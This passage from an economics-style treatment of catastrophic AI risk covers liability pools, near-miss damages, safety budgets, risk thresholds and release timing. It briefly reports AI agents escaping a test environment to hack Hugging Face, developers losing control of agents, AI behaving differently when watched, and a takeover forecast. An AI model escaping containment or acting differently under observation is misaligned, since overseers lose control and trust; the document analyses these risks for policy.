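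Neither requirement can cover a harm larger than anyone's assets. A minimum reserve as large as the harm would amount to a ban, since nobody could hold it, and a smaller reserve leaves the rest of the harm out of the firm's calculation. Insurance has the same problem because insurers also have limited liability. Bernoulli advised a man with 10,000 rubles not to sell insurance on the St Petersburg cargo. But a man with 1,000 rubles who would pay only what he had could expect to gain 710 rubles by selling it, more than twice what a rich seller could expect. If the ship sank, the merchant would recover only 1,800 of his 10,000 rubles.

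If insurers would raise the total payment to only $2 billion, the release firm would again stop after two months of work. It would make the same choice and pay the same premium if the accident could do $500 billion of harm. The average harm from that release would be $1.25 billion.

### Pooled liability for nuclear accidents

The United States met this problem early with nuclear power. Private insurers would not cover a major reactor accident, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. The act now requires the operator of each large plant to buy about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the country's reactors share the excess, up to roughly $160 million for each of about 95 reactors, which brings the total to around $16 billion. The operators owe nothing beyond that, though Congress has promised to review any accident that exceeds the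 total and take whatever action it finds necessary.

A pool is better at compensating victims than at deterring the operator who causes the accident. Suppose 50 firms, each with $100 million, agree to pay everything they have if any one of them has a $5,000 million accident. The pool then covers the victims' losses in full. But the firm considering the release loses only its own $100 million if the accident happens, so the release is still worth $18.8 million to it. The other 49 firms have a combined expected loss of $49 million from the release, so they have a strong reason to inspect that firm. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, for example, the American nuclear industry set up an institute whose members examine each other's plants.

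In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Cristian Trout proposes a similar arrangement for AI. Developers of the most advanced models would carry strict but capped liability for catastrophes and would have to insure it, and he expects the insurers to study and monitor the risk. Sharing losses would be harder among AI developers than among reactor operators because there are so few developers. The cap is also a problem because the public would bear any losses above it without collecting a premium. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated the cost of the Fukushima accident at 21.5 trillion yen, then almost $190 billion, which is more than ten times what the American pool could pay.

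### Charging for near misses

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil suggested in 2024 that courts could charge AI developers for catastrophic risk while they can still pay. When a system causes a small harm that could easily have been a disaster, the court would add punitive damages for the uninsurable risk the developer took.

For the release firm to face the full outside harm, the damages for each near miss would have to equal $4,900 million divided by the number of near misses per catastrophe. With 100 near misses per catastrophe, that is $49 million each, which the firm can pay, but with ten it is $490 million, which the firm can't. If the accident could do $500 billion of harm, near misses would have to be about 5,000 times as common as catastrophes for the firm to be able to pay. Some catastrophes may not be preceded by any near misses.

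American courts would also have to change their practice. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages should seldom reach ten times the compensation, and $49 million for an incident that did $1 million of harm would far exceed that limit. The damages also might not lead to the right kind of safety, since a developer might find it cheaper to prevent small, visible incidents than to make a disaster less likely.

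### Buffers made of time and testing

Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, borrows from Basel III, the international rules under which banks must hold more capital against riskier assets. The proposal covers AI systems that developers use internally, and it would start as a voluntary pilot. It scores each model in three ways:

- its possible reach if it misbehaves, which is its training compute multiplied by ratings from 0 to 1 for its autonomy and for how many users and systems it can affect;
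- the hours that experts have spent trying to break it, with less weight for testers who lack independence or access;
- how consistently it behaves safely under attack and in unfamiliar conditions.

Worse scores call for larger buffers. In Mehta's illustrative weights, an hour of testing with full access to a model's internals counts five times as much as an hour with ordinary outside access.

Mehta's buffers are only loosely comparable to bank capital, which pays a bank's creditors after a loss. The buffers consist of safety spending, time and independent audits, so they make a loss less likely but pay nobody if it happens. They are a form of safety regulation, which Shavell had listed among the remedies for judgment-proof firms. Regulation can work even if neither the firm nor an insurer could cover the harm. But the regulator has to know what to require, and a firm that complies pays nothing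 for the risk that remains. If the accident could do $500 billion of harm, a firm that had completed four compulsory months of safety work would still release, expecting to make about $7.9 million and to cost others more than $300 million.

Mehta's first score would be close to zero for a powerful model in complete isolation, because the model could reach nobody. The proposal sets a minimum reach rating for highly capable models in case the isolation fails.

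### California's suit against OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a supposedly closed environment got out and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. He calls the attack a predictable result of putting growth and speed ahead of safety, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit singles the company out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, according to the Associated Press in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has yet ruled on the claims.

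The suit resembles a charge for a near miss, since it rests partly on what the agents might have done to the public. But the fines it seeks are small, at $2,500 per violation for each defendant, according to *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (IBTimes UK, 2026). The complaint says OpenAI reported losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 violations, the two named defendants would together owe $400,000. The court could count many more, but OpenAI and its rival Anthropic account for about half of the $366 billion in AI venture capital that the Los Angeles Times says California attracted in 2026.

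California also wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI works and to take away any profits from the alleged misconduct. These remedies could matter more, because they don't depend on whether the company could pay for a catastrophe. If a court took the $20 million from every unsafe release, including the successful ones, the release firm would be left with only the 1 percent risk to its reserve. Releasing would then be worth minus $1 million to it, whether an accident did $5 billion of harm or $500 billion. But the court would have to reliably recognise unsafe releases before anything went badly wrong.

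It would also need information that is mostly held by the company. The count of 80 incidents came from OpenAI, and Bonta's office says the company has not answered its detailed questions about them. A developer that expects to be sued over every near miss it reports has a reason to report fewer.

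## Safety budgets

Damages and insurance premiums make risk expensive, but a regulator or a cautious firm can also limit the amount of risk directly. A *safety budget* is the total probability of catastrophe an actor allows itself over a stated period or series of actions. *Safety spending* is the money, time or computing power the actor uses to lower that probability. In the example release, four months of work costs $12 million in safety spending and reduces the probability of catastrophe counted against the safety budget from 1 percent to 0.0625 percent.

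### How risks add up

Limiting the risk of each release does not limit the total risk across releases. A firm that stays within its cap by keeping every release at a 0.1 percent risk of catastrophe has a 4.9 percent chance of catastrophe over 50 releases and a chance of just over 50 percent over 700.

Hazard, the chance of catastrophe per unit of time given that none has happened yet, makes risks easier to add. Suppose the hazard is h a month. Split the month into n short intervals, each with a chance h/n of catastrophe. The chance of surviving them all is (1 − h/n)^n, which approaches e^(−h) as the intervals get shorter. Surviving several months multiplies these factors, so the exponents add. If H is the sum of the hazards over the whole period, the probability of catastrophe is

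P = 1 − e^(−H).

A hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives a total hazard of H = 0.12 and P = 11.3 percent. Solving for H gives H = −ln(1 − P), so a 5 percent budget allows a total hazard of 0.0513. Divided equally over 50 releases, that is 0.00103 each, or a probability of about 0.10 percent. The example release, at 1 percent, uses ten times its share, and five like it would use almost the whole budget. It needs four months of safety work to fit within its share, as it does under the ruin limit of 0.1 percent.

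In the formula, each risk is the chance of catastrophe given that everything before it went well. An actor that does not know how its risks are related can add the probabilities, because the chance of at least one catastrophe never exceeds their sum. Fifty releases at 0.1 percent each therefore carry a total risk of at most 5 percent, even if one hidden flaw could make several of them fail.

An actor can also divide a budget within one product. In *CENTRY*, Banerjee and Raju (2026) split the risk budget of an AI system among its data, hardware and model. They treat the split as a working convention because the parts interact and behavior alone may not reveal which one is at fault.

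### Where to spend the budget

Equal shares are simple but often wasteful. Suppose 25 of the 50 products are harder to make safe, so that halving their risk costs $6 million instead of $3 million, and the firm can buy safety work in fractions of a month. With equal shares, the firm makes a total of about $261 million if every release succeeds, nearly all of it from the 25 easy products. Allowing each hard product twice the risk of an easy one raises this to $279 million with the same total risk. The firm makes even more, about $340 million, if it drops all but seven of the hard products and spreads their share of the risk over the remaining products.

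The *shadow price* of a budget is what the actor would gain from having slightly more of it. In a well-divided budget, another 0.01 percentage points of risk is worth the same wherever the actor uses it, because otherwise it could gain by moving risk from one product to another. For the original 50 identical releases and a 5 percent budget, another 0.01 percentage points would save the firm about $410,000, mostly in safety work, but cost outsiders $490,000 on average. The budget is therefore slightly too generous. The two amounts are equal at a budget of about 4.2 percent, and tightening it further would cost the firm more than it saved everyone else.

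The shadow price therefore connects a budget to a fixed penalty for ruin like the one in Arzac's formula. If a firm charged its product teams the shadow price for each unit of risk they take, the teams would divide the budget well without anyone setting their shares.

### Limits in other industries

Regulators and engineers already work with numerical limits on risk, though they respond very differently when someone exceeds one.

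| Activity | Limit | What happens above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| US nuclear power | A reactor should add at most 0.1 percent to its neighbours' risk of dying in an accident | The plant can keep running, since this is a goal and not a licence condition, but regulators may write stricter rules |
| Airliners | Less than one in a billion per flight-hour for each failure that would prevent a safe landing | The regulator refuses to certify the design, or orders repairs if the aircraft is already in service |
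| US commercial space launches | An average of at most one casualty among the public per 10,000 launches | The operator gets no licence to launch unless the regulator grants a waiver |
| Online services | A target such as 99.9 percent availability | The team stops releasing new features until the service is reliable again |

The aviation figure is one share of an overall accident budget. Past experience suggested about one serious accident per million flight-hours, with a tenth of them caused by the aircraft's own systems. Regulators wanted new designs to have no more than one such accident per ten million flight-hours. They assumed that an airliner could fail in about 100 potentially catastrophic ways and allowed each an equal share of the budget, one occurrence per billion flight-hours.

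People often quote the allowance for one type of failure as if it were the total. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes the aviation limit as one catastrophic event in 114,155 years of continuous flying, but that limit applies to a single type of failure. With 100 types, the allowance for the whole aircraft is one event in about 1,140 years.

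The launch and nuclear limits also do not cap total risk. If operators made 200 launches a year, each at the limit, they would injure or kill an average of 0.02 members of the public a year, and the limit would not stop them from making 2,000. American nuclear regulators also use a benchmark of one damaged reactor core per 10,000 years of operation. If each of the country's roughly 95 reactors only just met it, the chance of at least one damaged core would be about 1 percent a year and 32 percent over 40 years.

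British nuclear regulators use two limits for the risk of death to a member of the public. They consider the risk unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*). Between the two limits, the operator must still reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

The software rule, which Google's engineers popularised, is the only one of these with a balance that falls as failures occur. A service with a 99.9 percent target may be down for about 43 minutes in 30 days. Those minutes are its *error budget*. Once outages have used them up, the team puts new releases on hold and works on reliability. The team can do this because outages are frequent and short, and it can time them. A firm whose releases each carry a 1 percent risk of catastrophe can't track its risk this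 way. After 49 successes it has used up several times a 5 percent budget, yet it has recorded no losses. It has to subtract each release's estimated risk from the budget before the release happens, because a halt after the first failure would come too late.

### Risk thresholds for AI

Koessler and colleagues, at the Centre for the Governance of AI, consider how AI companies could use such limits. A *risk threshold* is a limit on the likelihood of a harm of a given severity. For example, a company might limit how many percentage points it adds to the chance of cybercrime causing a given amount of economic damage. Before a release, the company would estimate the risk. If it exceeded the threshold, the company would add safeguards and estimate the risk again.

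Koessler and colleagues see several advantages in risk thresholds. A company that sets its limit in advance can't decide what risk is acceptable after it already wants to release. It can also compare safety work on different dangers in the same units, and replace one safeguard with a better one. But estimates of AI risk are very unreliable, and a threshold gives the company a reason to produce low ones. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help decide which capabilities call for which safeguards, and then base release decisions mainly on tests of those capabilities.

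A threshold for single decisions does not limit the total risk from many decisions, as a safety budget does. In their example, a company accepts a 0.01 percent increase in the risk that someone acquires a biological weapon with its system's help. Ten such releases would increase the risk by about 0.1 percent in total.

Campos and colleagues come closer to a budget by defining *risk tolerance* as the total risk that society is willing to accept from AI systems, which they prefer to state as probability times severity per unit of time. A developer then turns the tolerance into pairs of measurable conditions. Each pair combines a warning level, such as a score on a test of hacking skill, with how well the safeguards must work once a model reaches that level. Any two of the tolerance, the risk without safeguards and the required effectiveness of the safeguards determine the third. For example,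 if the tolerance is a 1 percent chance of a certain disaster per year, and a model above the warning level would bring a 4 percent chance without safeguards, the safeguards must prevent at least three quarters of those disasters.

One of their sample tolerances is a 10 percent chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Over ten years, that allows a 65 percent chance.

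Campos and colleagues want regulators to set the tolerance through a democratic process. Government agencies already commonly define acceptable risk in nuclear power, food, medicine and aviation, according to *Establishing ai risk thresholds*, a report from the Brussels think tank CFG. The 166 experts in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) generally agreed that neither AI companies nor governments should set thresholds alone.

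Whoever sets the limit will have trouble allocating the permitted risk to the releases that offer the most benefit for that risk. AIGI's *Gold standard risk tiers convening* (2025), from an AI governance group at Oxford, recommends that decision-makers weigh a release's benefits alongside its risks, but finds those benefits difficult to estimate.

### A cap of 1 percent a month

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, gives a numerical example in *How to pace the US frontier*. It proposes that independent assessors with the same access as employees estimate each leading company's risk for the coming period. The government would average the estimates and hold each company to a limit, for instance a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per month.

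The monthly maximum of 1 percent comes from a hypothetical case in which three companies go from AI that fully automates coding to AI that beats the best human experts at virtually everything. At full speed, this takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance that AI irreversibly takes control. With the assessors in place, the risk falls to about 40 percent while the United States stays ahead of China. If each of the three companies runs a 1 percent risk a month, their combined risk reaches 40 percent after about 17 months and 66 percent after three years. The AI Futures Project would set the actual monthly maximum above 1 percent because the early months are probably safer than the later ones.

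The group admits that a limit of 1 percent a month is "enormously high" and compares it with the aviation limit of one in a billion per hour. The proposed limit allows about 14,000 times as much risk per hour, for an outcome far worse than a plane crash. The group defends the proposal as an improvement on what would otherwise happen. Unlike a fixed limit on research, a limit on risk also rewards a company for choosing a safer design or withdrawing a model that misbehaves. The drawbacks are that the assessors may be wrong, companies will press them for low risk estimates, and a hostile government could use their judgments to punish a company it dislikes.

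Regulators may also want to limit delay, so that a rival does not get ahead. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, calculates when they can promise both a monthly cap on risk and a deadline. The main inputs are the AI Futures Project's example numbers: 18 months at full speed, a 75 percent risk without the assessors and 40 percent with them, three companies, and a rival that would need 12 months to catch up. Gan, an economist, presents the results as implications of those judgments, not as estimates. The calculation caps the hazard at 0.0492 a month for the three companies together, or about 1.6 percent each.

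The first part of the calculation shows when the two promises are incompatible.

1. Without any safety research, the final model would have a hazard of 2.82 a month, which means a 94 percent chance of catastrophe within a month. That is 57 times the cap, so research has to halve the hazard 5.8 times.
2. The drop from 75 to 40 percent implies a certain productivity of safety research. At that productivity, a company that used all its computing power for safety would need almost three months per halving, or about 17 months in total.
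3. The deadline allows 30 months, the original 18 plus 12.
4. If safety research is less than 17/30, or 0.57, as productive as assumed, no plan can meet both the cap and the deadline.

The 0.57 figure is optimistic because it leaves no computing power for building the model. Gan therefore also looks for a workable plan, in which the company spends the first 12 months entirely on safety research and then follows its original development schedule a year late. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so the same development needs only an eighth of it instead of half, and nearly all the rest can go to safety. Under this plan, the company can keep both promises if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. Between 0.57 and 0.69, it remains open whether the company can keep both.

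At 0.69, the plan leaves an 8 percent risk of catastrophe. Customers get nothing for 30 months, so they lose 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years. If regulators could be sure of the full assumed productivity, a plan with 7.5 months of safety research would leave the same 8 percent risk, and customers would lose 4.1 percent of that value.

The weakest assumption is that lessons from early models still help make later ones safe. If half of that knowledge is useless by the final model, the 12-month plan fails even at the assumed productivity. Nobody has measured that productivity, and the assumed figure comes from one group's guess about how much its own proposal would help.

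Gan's numbers also show that a monthly cap can leave the total risk high. A hazard at the cap of 0.0492 a month for 30 months gives a 77 percent chance of catastrophe, slightly more than the 75 percent assumed with no cap. The plans' total risk is much lower only because their hazard is far below the cap most of the time. A 5 percent safety budget for the whole 30 months would limit the total directly. Spread evenly over three companies and all 30 months, it would allow each company about 0.06 percent a month.

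### How much to spend on safety

An actor should keep paying for safety until the next dollar prevents less than a dollar of expected loss. When everyone's losses count, the example firm should stop spending after four months, because a fifth month would cost $3 million and reduce expected loss by about $1.6 million.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, applies the same test to a whole country. If s is the share of national income that goes to reducing the risk, the best s satisfies

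s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. The value of life is the number of years of consumption that a person's remaining life is worth, which is about 180 if American agencies are right to value a life at $10 million. If effectiveness is 0.01 and the risk is 1 percent, both of which Jones considers low, the right-hand side is 0.018 and the country should spend about 1.8 percent of its income.

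The full model gives much larger numbers. Jones assumes a 1 percent risk of extinction at the end of ten years and assumes that spending could remove up to half of it. Spending a whole year's income would remove half of that removable risk. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of income every year for the ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. The calculation counts only people alive today. For comparison, Jones estimates that Americans gave up about 4 percent of a year's income during the Covid-19 pandemic, when they faced a 0.3 percent risk of death.

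The best share of income to spend on safety can also be zero. If the risk is 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, or if spending is only a fifth as effective, even the first dollar costs more than it is worth. When Jones drew the uncertain inputs at random ten million times, the best share averaged 8.1 percent of income but was zero in a third of the draws. Jones therefore makes a good case that the right amount could be very large, but choosing an amount requires evidence of how effective safety spending is, and Jones has to assume its effectiveness.

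Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, expect a list of specific measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters to cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade. They expect the measures together to lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. Since five billion is at least 5/9 of the world's population, this reduction would save an average of 181,500 American lives. Those lives are worth $1.27 trillion at $7 million each, the lowest value the Department of Transportation uses. Discounting at 7 percent a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion, which is well above the cost.

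They aim to show that the case for such spending does not depend on the welfare of future generations. They think a policy that gave those generations overwhelming weight would demand sacrifices no democracy would accept. The calculation depends on the figure of 0.1 points, which they defend as a low bar but do not derive. The programme would not be worthwhile if the true figure were below about 0.06. The calculation also supports little spending on AI, since they allot AI safety and governance at most $10 billion of an itemised $320 billion, and most of the rest goes to pandemics.

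Shulman and Thornley's programme costs about $120 per American a year, far less than the roughly $13,400 in Jones's main case. The two approaches are compatible because Shulman and Thornley test whether a particular list of measures is worth buying, while Jones looks for the best total to spend if more money always buys more safety. A government could buy the listed measures first and see what they achieve.

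An AI company's safety spending is largely computing power, which it must take from other uses. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) asks whether to take it from customers or from research on stronger models. The hypothetical company starts with 45 percent of its computing power serving customers, 50 percent in capabilities research and 5 percent in safety. If regulators let customers lose 11.5 percent of the services they would otherwise have received over the 18 months, using that whole allowance for safety research, most heavily at the start, cuts the risk from 75 to 51 percent without delaying any model. The best rule tested that also slowed capabilities research lowered the risk by less than one further percentage point.

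Taking computing power from customers does less harm in this case than taking it from capability research. Finishing the strongest model frees a great deal of computing power for customers, so they lose more from a delay than from a temporary cut. The company would do better to take some computing power from capability research if it could not give customers the freed computing power, or if research already used more than about 64 percent of the total. Gan cites one leading company's accounts for 2026, in which at least 73 percent of spending on computing power went to something other than serving paying customers.

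### Showing that a risk is small

The main objection to safety budgets is that nobody can measure the probabilities. To show with 95 percent confidence that the risk of a release is below 0.1 percent, a firm needs about 3,000 independent trials without a failure, since 0.999^3000 is just under 0.05. If one trial fails, the firm needs about 4,700 trials in total.

The firm can't use real releases as the trials. If the risk were exactly 0.1 percent, 3,000 releases would have a 95 percent chance of causing at least one catastrophe, and would take 250 years at one a month. Laboratory tests are safer, but they are useful evidence only if they resemble real use and fail independently. Three thousand similar tests may all miss the same flaw. An AI system may also behave differently when someone is watching, and Shulman and Thornley mention documented cases.

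Engineers get around this by testing parts separately. Suppose a catastrophe requires two safeguards to fail together. If each fails at most 3.2 percent of the time, and the failures are independent, both fail at most about 0.1 percent of the time. About 95 clean trials of each safeguard are enough to support the 3.2 percent figure. Aircraft makers use roughly this argument to support a failure rate of one in a billion flight hours without flying a billion hours. But if a single cause, such as a stolen password, disables both safeguards once in 100 releases, the risk is at least 1 percent, however well each safeguard did in its own tests.

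The argument for safety may be wrong. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg pointed out in *Probing the Improbable* (2010) that this possibility can outweigh a very small estimated risk. If an analysis puts the risk at one in a million, but there is a 1 percent chance that the analysis is flawed and a 10 percent risk if it is, the overall risk is about 0.1 percent, and making the original estimate more precise would not change that.

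For advanced AI, the estimates do not agree even roughly. Gan contrasts the AI Futures Project's 75 percent with a forecasting group's 25 percent for an AI takeover by 2100 and with medians of 5 to 10 percent in surveys of AI researchers. These estimates cover different events and periods, but differences in wording probably do not explain the whole gap. A company that could choose its assessors could therefore make almost any plan fit its safety budget.

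This objection is strong against using a budget as a precise rule but weaker against having a budget at all, because a company that releases a product accepts some risk whether or not it writes down a number. One way to handle the uncertainty is to count each release against the budget at the highest risk the evidence has not ruled out. That would be 1 percent after 299 realistic trials without a failure and 0.1 percent after 3,000, so the firm gains by testing more. The drawback is that many safe products would wait a long time, and systems that cannot be tested realistically would never qualify. Regulators who find that too strict have to accept judgment in place of evidence, and should at least take it from people the company does not pay.

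### Resetting, using up and multiplying a budget

A firm that renews a 5 percent risk budget every year allows itself a 40 percent chance of catastrophe over ten years. The budget for a fixed series of releases has a similar weakness. If the firm has survived 25 releases and used its whole 5 percent, its managers can correctly argue that those risks are past and don't make the next release more dangerous. If 5 percent was acceptable at the start, it is hard to say why a fresh 5 percent is not acceptable now. The limit therefore holds only if the firm has bound itself in advance or somebody else enforces it. A fixed charge for each unit of risk avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on past risks, but it doesn't limit the total either.

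Some firms will also treat the budget as an allowance to use in full. With four months of work on each of the 50 releases, the example firm would take a total risk of 3.1 percent. It could stop after three months on 32 of them and still stay within 5 percent. That would save it $96 million but add an average of $98 million to the harm outsiders suffer. The British duty to keep reducing risk below the limit exists to prevent this. Charging the firm for the harm it expects to cause would also prevent it.

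Total risk also grows with the number of firms when each has its own budget. If three firms each allow themselves 5 percent, the chance of at least one catastrophe can reach 14 percent, and with 20 firms it can reach 64 percent. AIGI observes that scholars usually discuss how individual AI companies manage risk, although society bears the risk from all of them together. A regulator could instead set one budget for the industry and let firms trade their shares, as they do with pollution permits, so that the risk goes to the products that gain most from it. Every new firm would have to buy its share from the others. But a regulator can measure pollution, whereas this scheme would rely on firms' estimates of their own risk, and a firm that underestimated its risk would have spare shares to sell.

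## When to release and when to wait

A safety budget limits how much risk an actor takes, but the actor still has to decide when to take it. The firm in the example can release the product to everyone now, release it to a few customers first, wait, or abandon it. While waiting, the firm can make the product safer or find out how dangerous the product already is.

### How long to keep working

The table shows the value of the release, in millions of dollars, after each additional month of safety work. Abandoning the product today is worth zero.

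| Months of work | Probability of catastrophe | Value counting all harm | Value to the firm alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 percent | −30.2 | 18.8 |
| 1 | 0.5 percent | −8.1 | 16.4 |
| 2 | 0.25 percent | 1.5 | 13.7 |
| 3 | 0.125 percent | 4.7 | 10.9 |
| 4 | 0.0625 percent | 4.9 | 7.9 |
| 5 | 0.03125 percent | 3.4 | 5.0 |

If the firm counts all harm, waiting four months is still best. Another month is worth its cost as long as the risk is above about 0.12 percent, regardless of how much the firm has already spent. A firm that counts only its own capped loss should still release immediately.

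The best plan changes if the work stops helping. If the risk stops falling at 0.5 percent after the first month, the firm should give up on the release. If it stops falling at 0.25 percent, the firm should release after two months and expect a small net benefit.

Usually the firm will not know in advance whether the work will help. Suppose the work either halves the risk every month or does nothing, and one month is enough to tell which. If the work helps, the firm continues it for four months in total, and the plan is worth $4.9 million. If it doesn't, the firm abandons the product and has lost $3 million. Starting is worthwhile if the work has more than a 38 percent chance of helping. A firm that had to commit now to four months of work followed by a release would need a chance of about 90 percent.

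A firm's reserve may also run out before the work is done. A firm with $10 million can pay for three months of work and stay in business, and three months is nearly as good as four. A firm with $5 million can pay for only one month, after which releasing would still do more harm than good, so it should abandon the product or find a partner to pay for the rest of the work.

### Option value

The freedom to abandon the product later has value in itself, which economists call *option value*. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher illustrated it with the example of building on wild land in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). A developer who waits can still build next year, but one who builds now cannot restore the land if people later learn that it was worth more untouched. Arrow and Fisher showed that this loss of flexibility counts against building even for someone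 who is neutral about risk. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the same reasoning to business in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). A firm should make an irreversible investment only if the expected return covers both the cost and the value of the option it gives up by investing now.

Option value depends on two conditions, that the mistake is hard to undo and that useful information will arrive. To see how each matters, suppose that 99 in 100 products like the firm's are sound and one has a hidden flaw that is certain to cause the catastrophe. A month-long test costs $3 million and always finds the flaw. Waiting for the result is worth

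0.99 × 20 − 3 = 16.8

million dollars, compared with −30.2 for releasing today. If there were no test, the firm would learn nothing by waiting and should abandon the product. If the firm could instead withdraw a flawed product after only $50 million of harm, releasing today would be worth $19.3 million, which is more than waiting for the test.

The test has to be fairly good at catching flaws. If it misses a third of flawed products, the remaining danger cancels almost all the benefit of releasing those that pass.

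### Releasing to a few

A limited release can make an irreversible mistake smaller. Suppose the firm first releases to 1 percent of its customers, and the harm from a flaw shrinks in proportion, to $50 million. If the trial always reveals the flaw, the plan is worth the same $19.3 million. A firm that ignores harm to outsiders would make $18.8 million on average from a full release. The trial is better even for that firm because it can survive a $50 million loss, and it is worth running if the delay costs the firm less than $0.5 million.

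But some flaws appear only at full scale. A failure that strikes one customer in a million has about a 1 percent chance of appearing among 10,000 customers. Other failures need many users to interact, or take years to develop. If the trial reveals a share d of dangerous flaws, then a trial followed by a full release is worth

−30.2 + 49.5 × d

million dollars. This is positive only if the trial would reveal at least 61 percent of them. With d at zero, a clean trial leaves the risk at 1 percent, and the firm may be more confident than before without any reason to be.

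A limited release also fails if the firm cannot keep it limited. A modified organism can spread beyond its test field, and the few people allowed to download an AI model can copy it for others. If the first failure can do the full $5,000 million of harm, the trial exposes the firm to the danger it was meant to detect. The firm should then look for evidence that does not require a release, such as results from tests in a closed laboratory, or abandon the product.

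### Gradual adoption

A whole economy can also adopt a technology in stages. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a new technology that any sector can adopt. It grows faster than the old one but may turn out to have many harmful uses. If that disaster happens, some sectors will be unable to switch back. The paper's example is schools, which might be unable to remove language models even after discovering that they harm learning.

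As time passes without a disaster, people have more reason to think that none is coming. If the initial chance of a disaster is 20 percent, and a coming disaster would arrive at a rate of 10 percent a year, the chance falls to 8 percent after ten quiet years and 3 percent after 20. A sector should adopt the technology when

gain this year > p × λ × η × (lasting loss if the sector is stuck),

where p is the current chance that a disaster is coming, λ is the rate at which it would arrive, and η is the chance that the sector could not switch back. Sectors where the harm would be small should therefore go first. For many plausible numbers, adoption starts slowly and speeds up only once people are fairly sure that the technology is safe.

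Surprisingly, the model implies that a technology that improves faster should often spread more slowly. Suppose the new technology produces twice as much as the old one, the chance of disaster is 10 percent, λ is 10 percent a year and η is one half. People discount the future at 5 percent a year, and the old technology improves by 2 percent a year. If the new technology improves by 3 percent a year, a sector should adopt it when the yearly damage after a disaster would be less than about 2.7 times the sector's output. If the new technology improves by 4 percent a year, the limit falls to 1.8 times.

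One reason is that Acemoglu and Lensman assume that more capable technology does proportionally more damage. The other is that when growth is fast, most of the benefits lie far in the future, so a short delay loses few of them. Acemoglu and Lensman note in the 2023 working-paper version that the result can reverse if the technology would still produce more than it destroys after a disaster.

The case for waiting also depends on people learning about the danger at the same speed however many sectors use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this assumption by arguing that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. If people can learn about the danger only by using the technology, a society that waits learns nothing and needs something more like the firm's limited trial.

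Without regulation, firms adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. Sectors may also adopt it in the wrong order. For example, a social media company could profit from AI-generated disinformation that could be disastrous for democracy. Taxes set separately for each sector could correct this. If a government cannot tailor taxes this way, it could still ban the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough.

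### Speed limits

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a firm that learns both by scaling a technology up and by waiting, but can never scale it back down. The regulator knows no more than the firm and may know much less. She also doesn't know exactly what the firm wants, only that it is keener to scale up than society is. The firm might be keener, for example, because it ignores some of the harm or captures an outsized share of the gains.

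Koh and Sanguanmoo's solution is an *adaptive speed limit*. The regulator works out how far she would scale the technology at each date if she controlled it herself, using only what she knows. She caps the firm at that level and updates the cap as evidence comes in. The firm can scale more slowly.

They prove that no policy, including a tax, guarantees society more in the worst case than the speed limit does. If the firm has no private information, the limit gives the regulator as much as direct control would. If the firm goes slower than the limit allows, it has bad news or wants to wait for more information. Since the firm is keener than society to go ahead, any reason for it to hold back is also a good reason for society to hold back. Among policies with this guarantee, the speed limit is the only one the regulator would never have reason to replace later. That matters because a firm might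 otherwise change its behavior to influence the next rule.

The argument fails if the firm is more cautious than society, because a cap cannot make it go faster. A firm might be this cautious if, for instance, it pays for the accidents while its customers get most of the benefit. A cap also prevents the firm from acting on good news that only it has, so a regulator who cares about the average result may prefer another policy. The regulator must also be able to see how far the firm has scaled the technology and stop it at the limit.

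Slowing down can also give people time to reduce the danger, as the firm does with its monthly safety work. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that a speed limit is still the best policy when it does, with the limit adjusted for the expected progress.

### Risk from time and risk from advances

Waiting is less attractive if the present is already dangerous. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* credits Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) with distinguishing two kinds of risk. *State risk* builds up for as long as a dangerous situation lasts, like the risk of war between countries with nuclear weapons. *Transition risk*, which Bostrom called step risk, comes from making a particular advance, like the 1 percent risk of the firm's release.

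Suppose the new product would replace an old version that has a 0.1 percent chance each month of causing the same $5,000 million accident, and the firm can't withdraw the old version in the meantime. A month of waiting then costs about $8 million instead of $3 million, and the firm should release after two months instead of four.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, apply this to civilisation as a whole. Suppose the hazard depends only on the level of technology. The total hazard is then the sum, over all levels, of

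(hazard at that level) × (time spent there).

Faster progress reduces the time spent at every level, so it lowers the total risk of catastrophe unless catastrophe is certain either way. If civilisation must pass through a stage with a hazard of 1 percent a year, the chance of catastrophe is 39 percent if the stage lasts 50 years and 22 percent if it lasts 25. Staying at that stage forever would make catastrophe certain.

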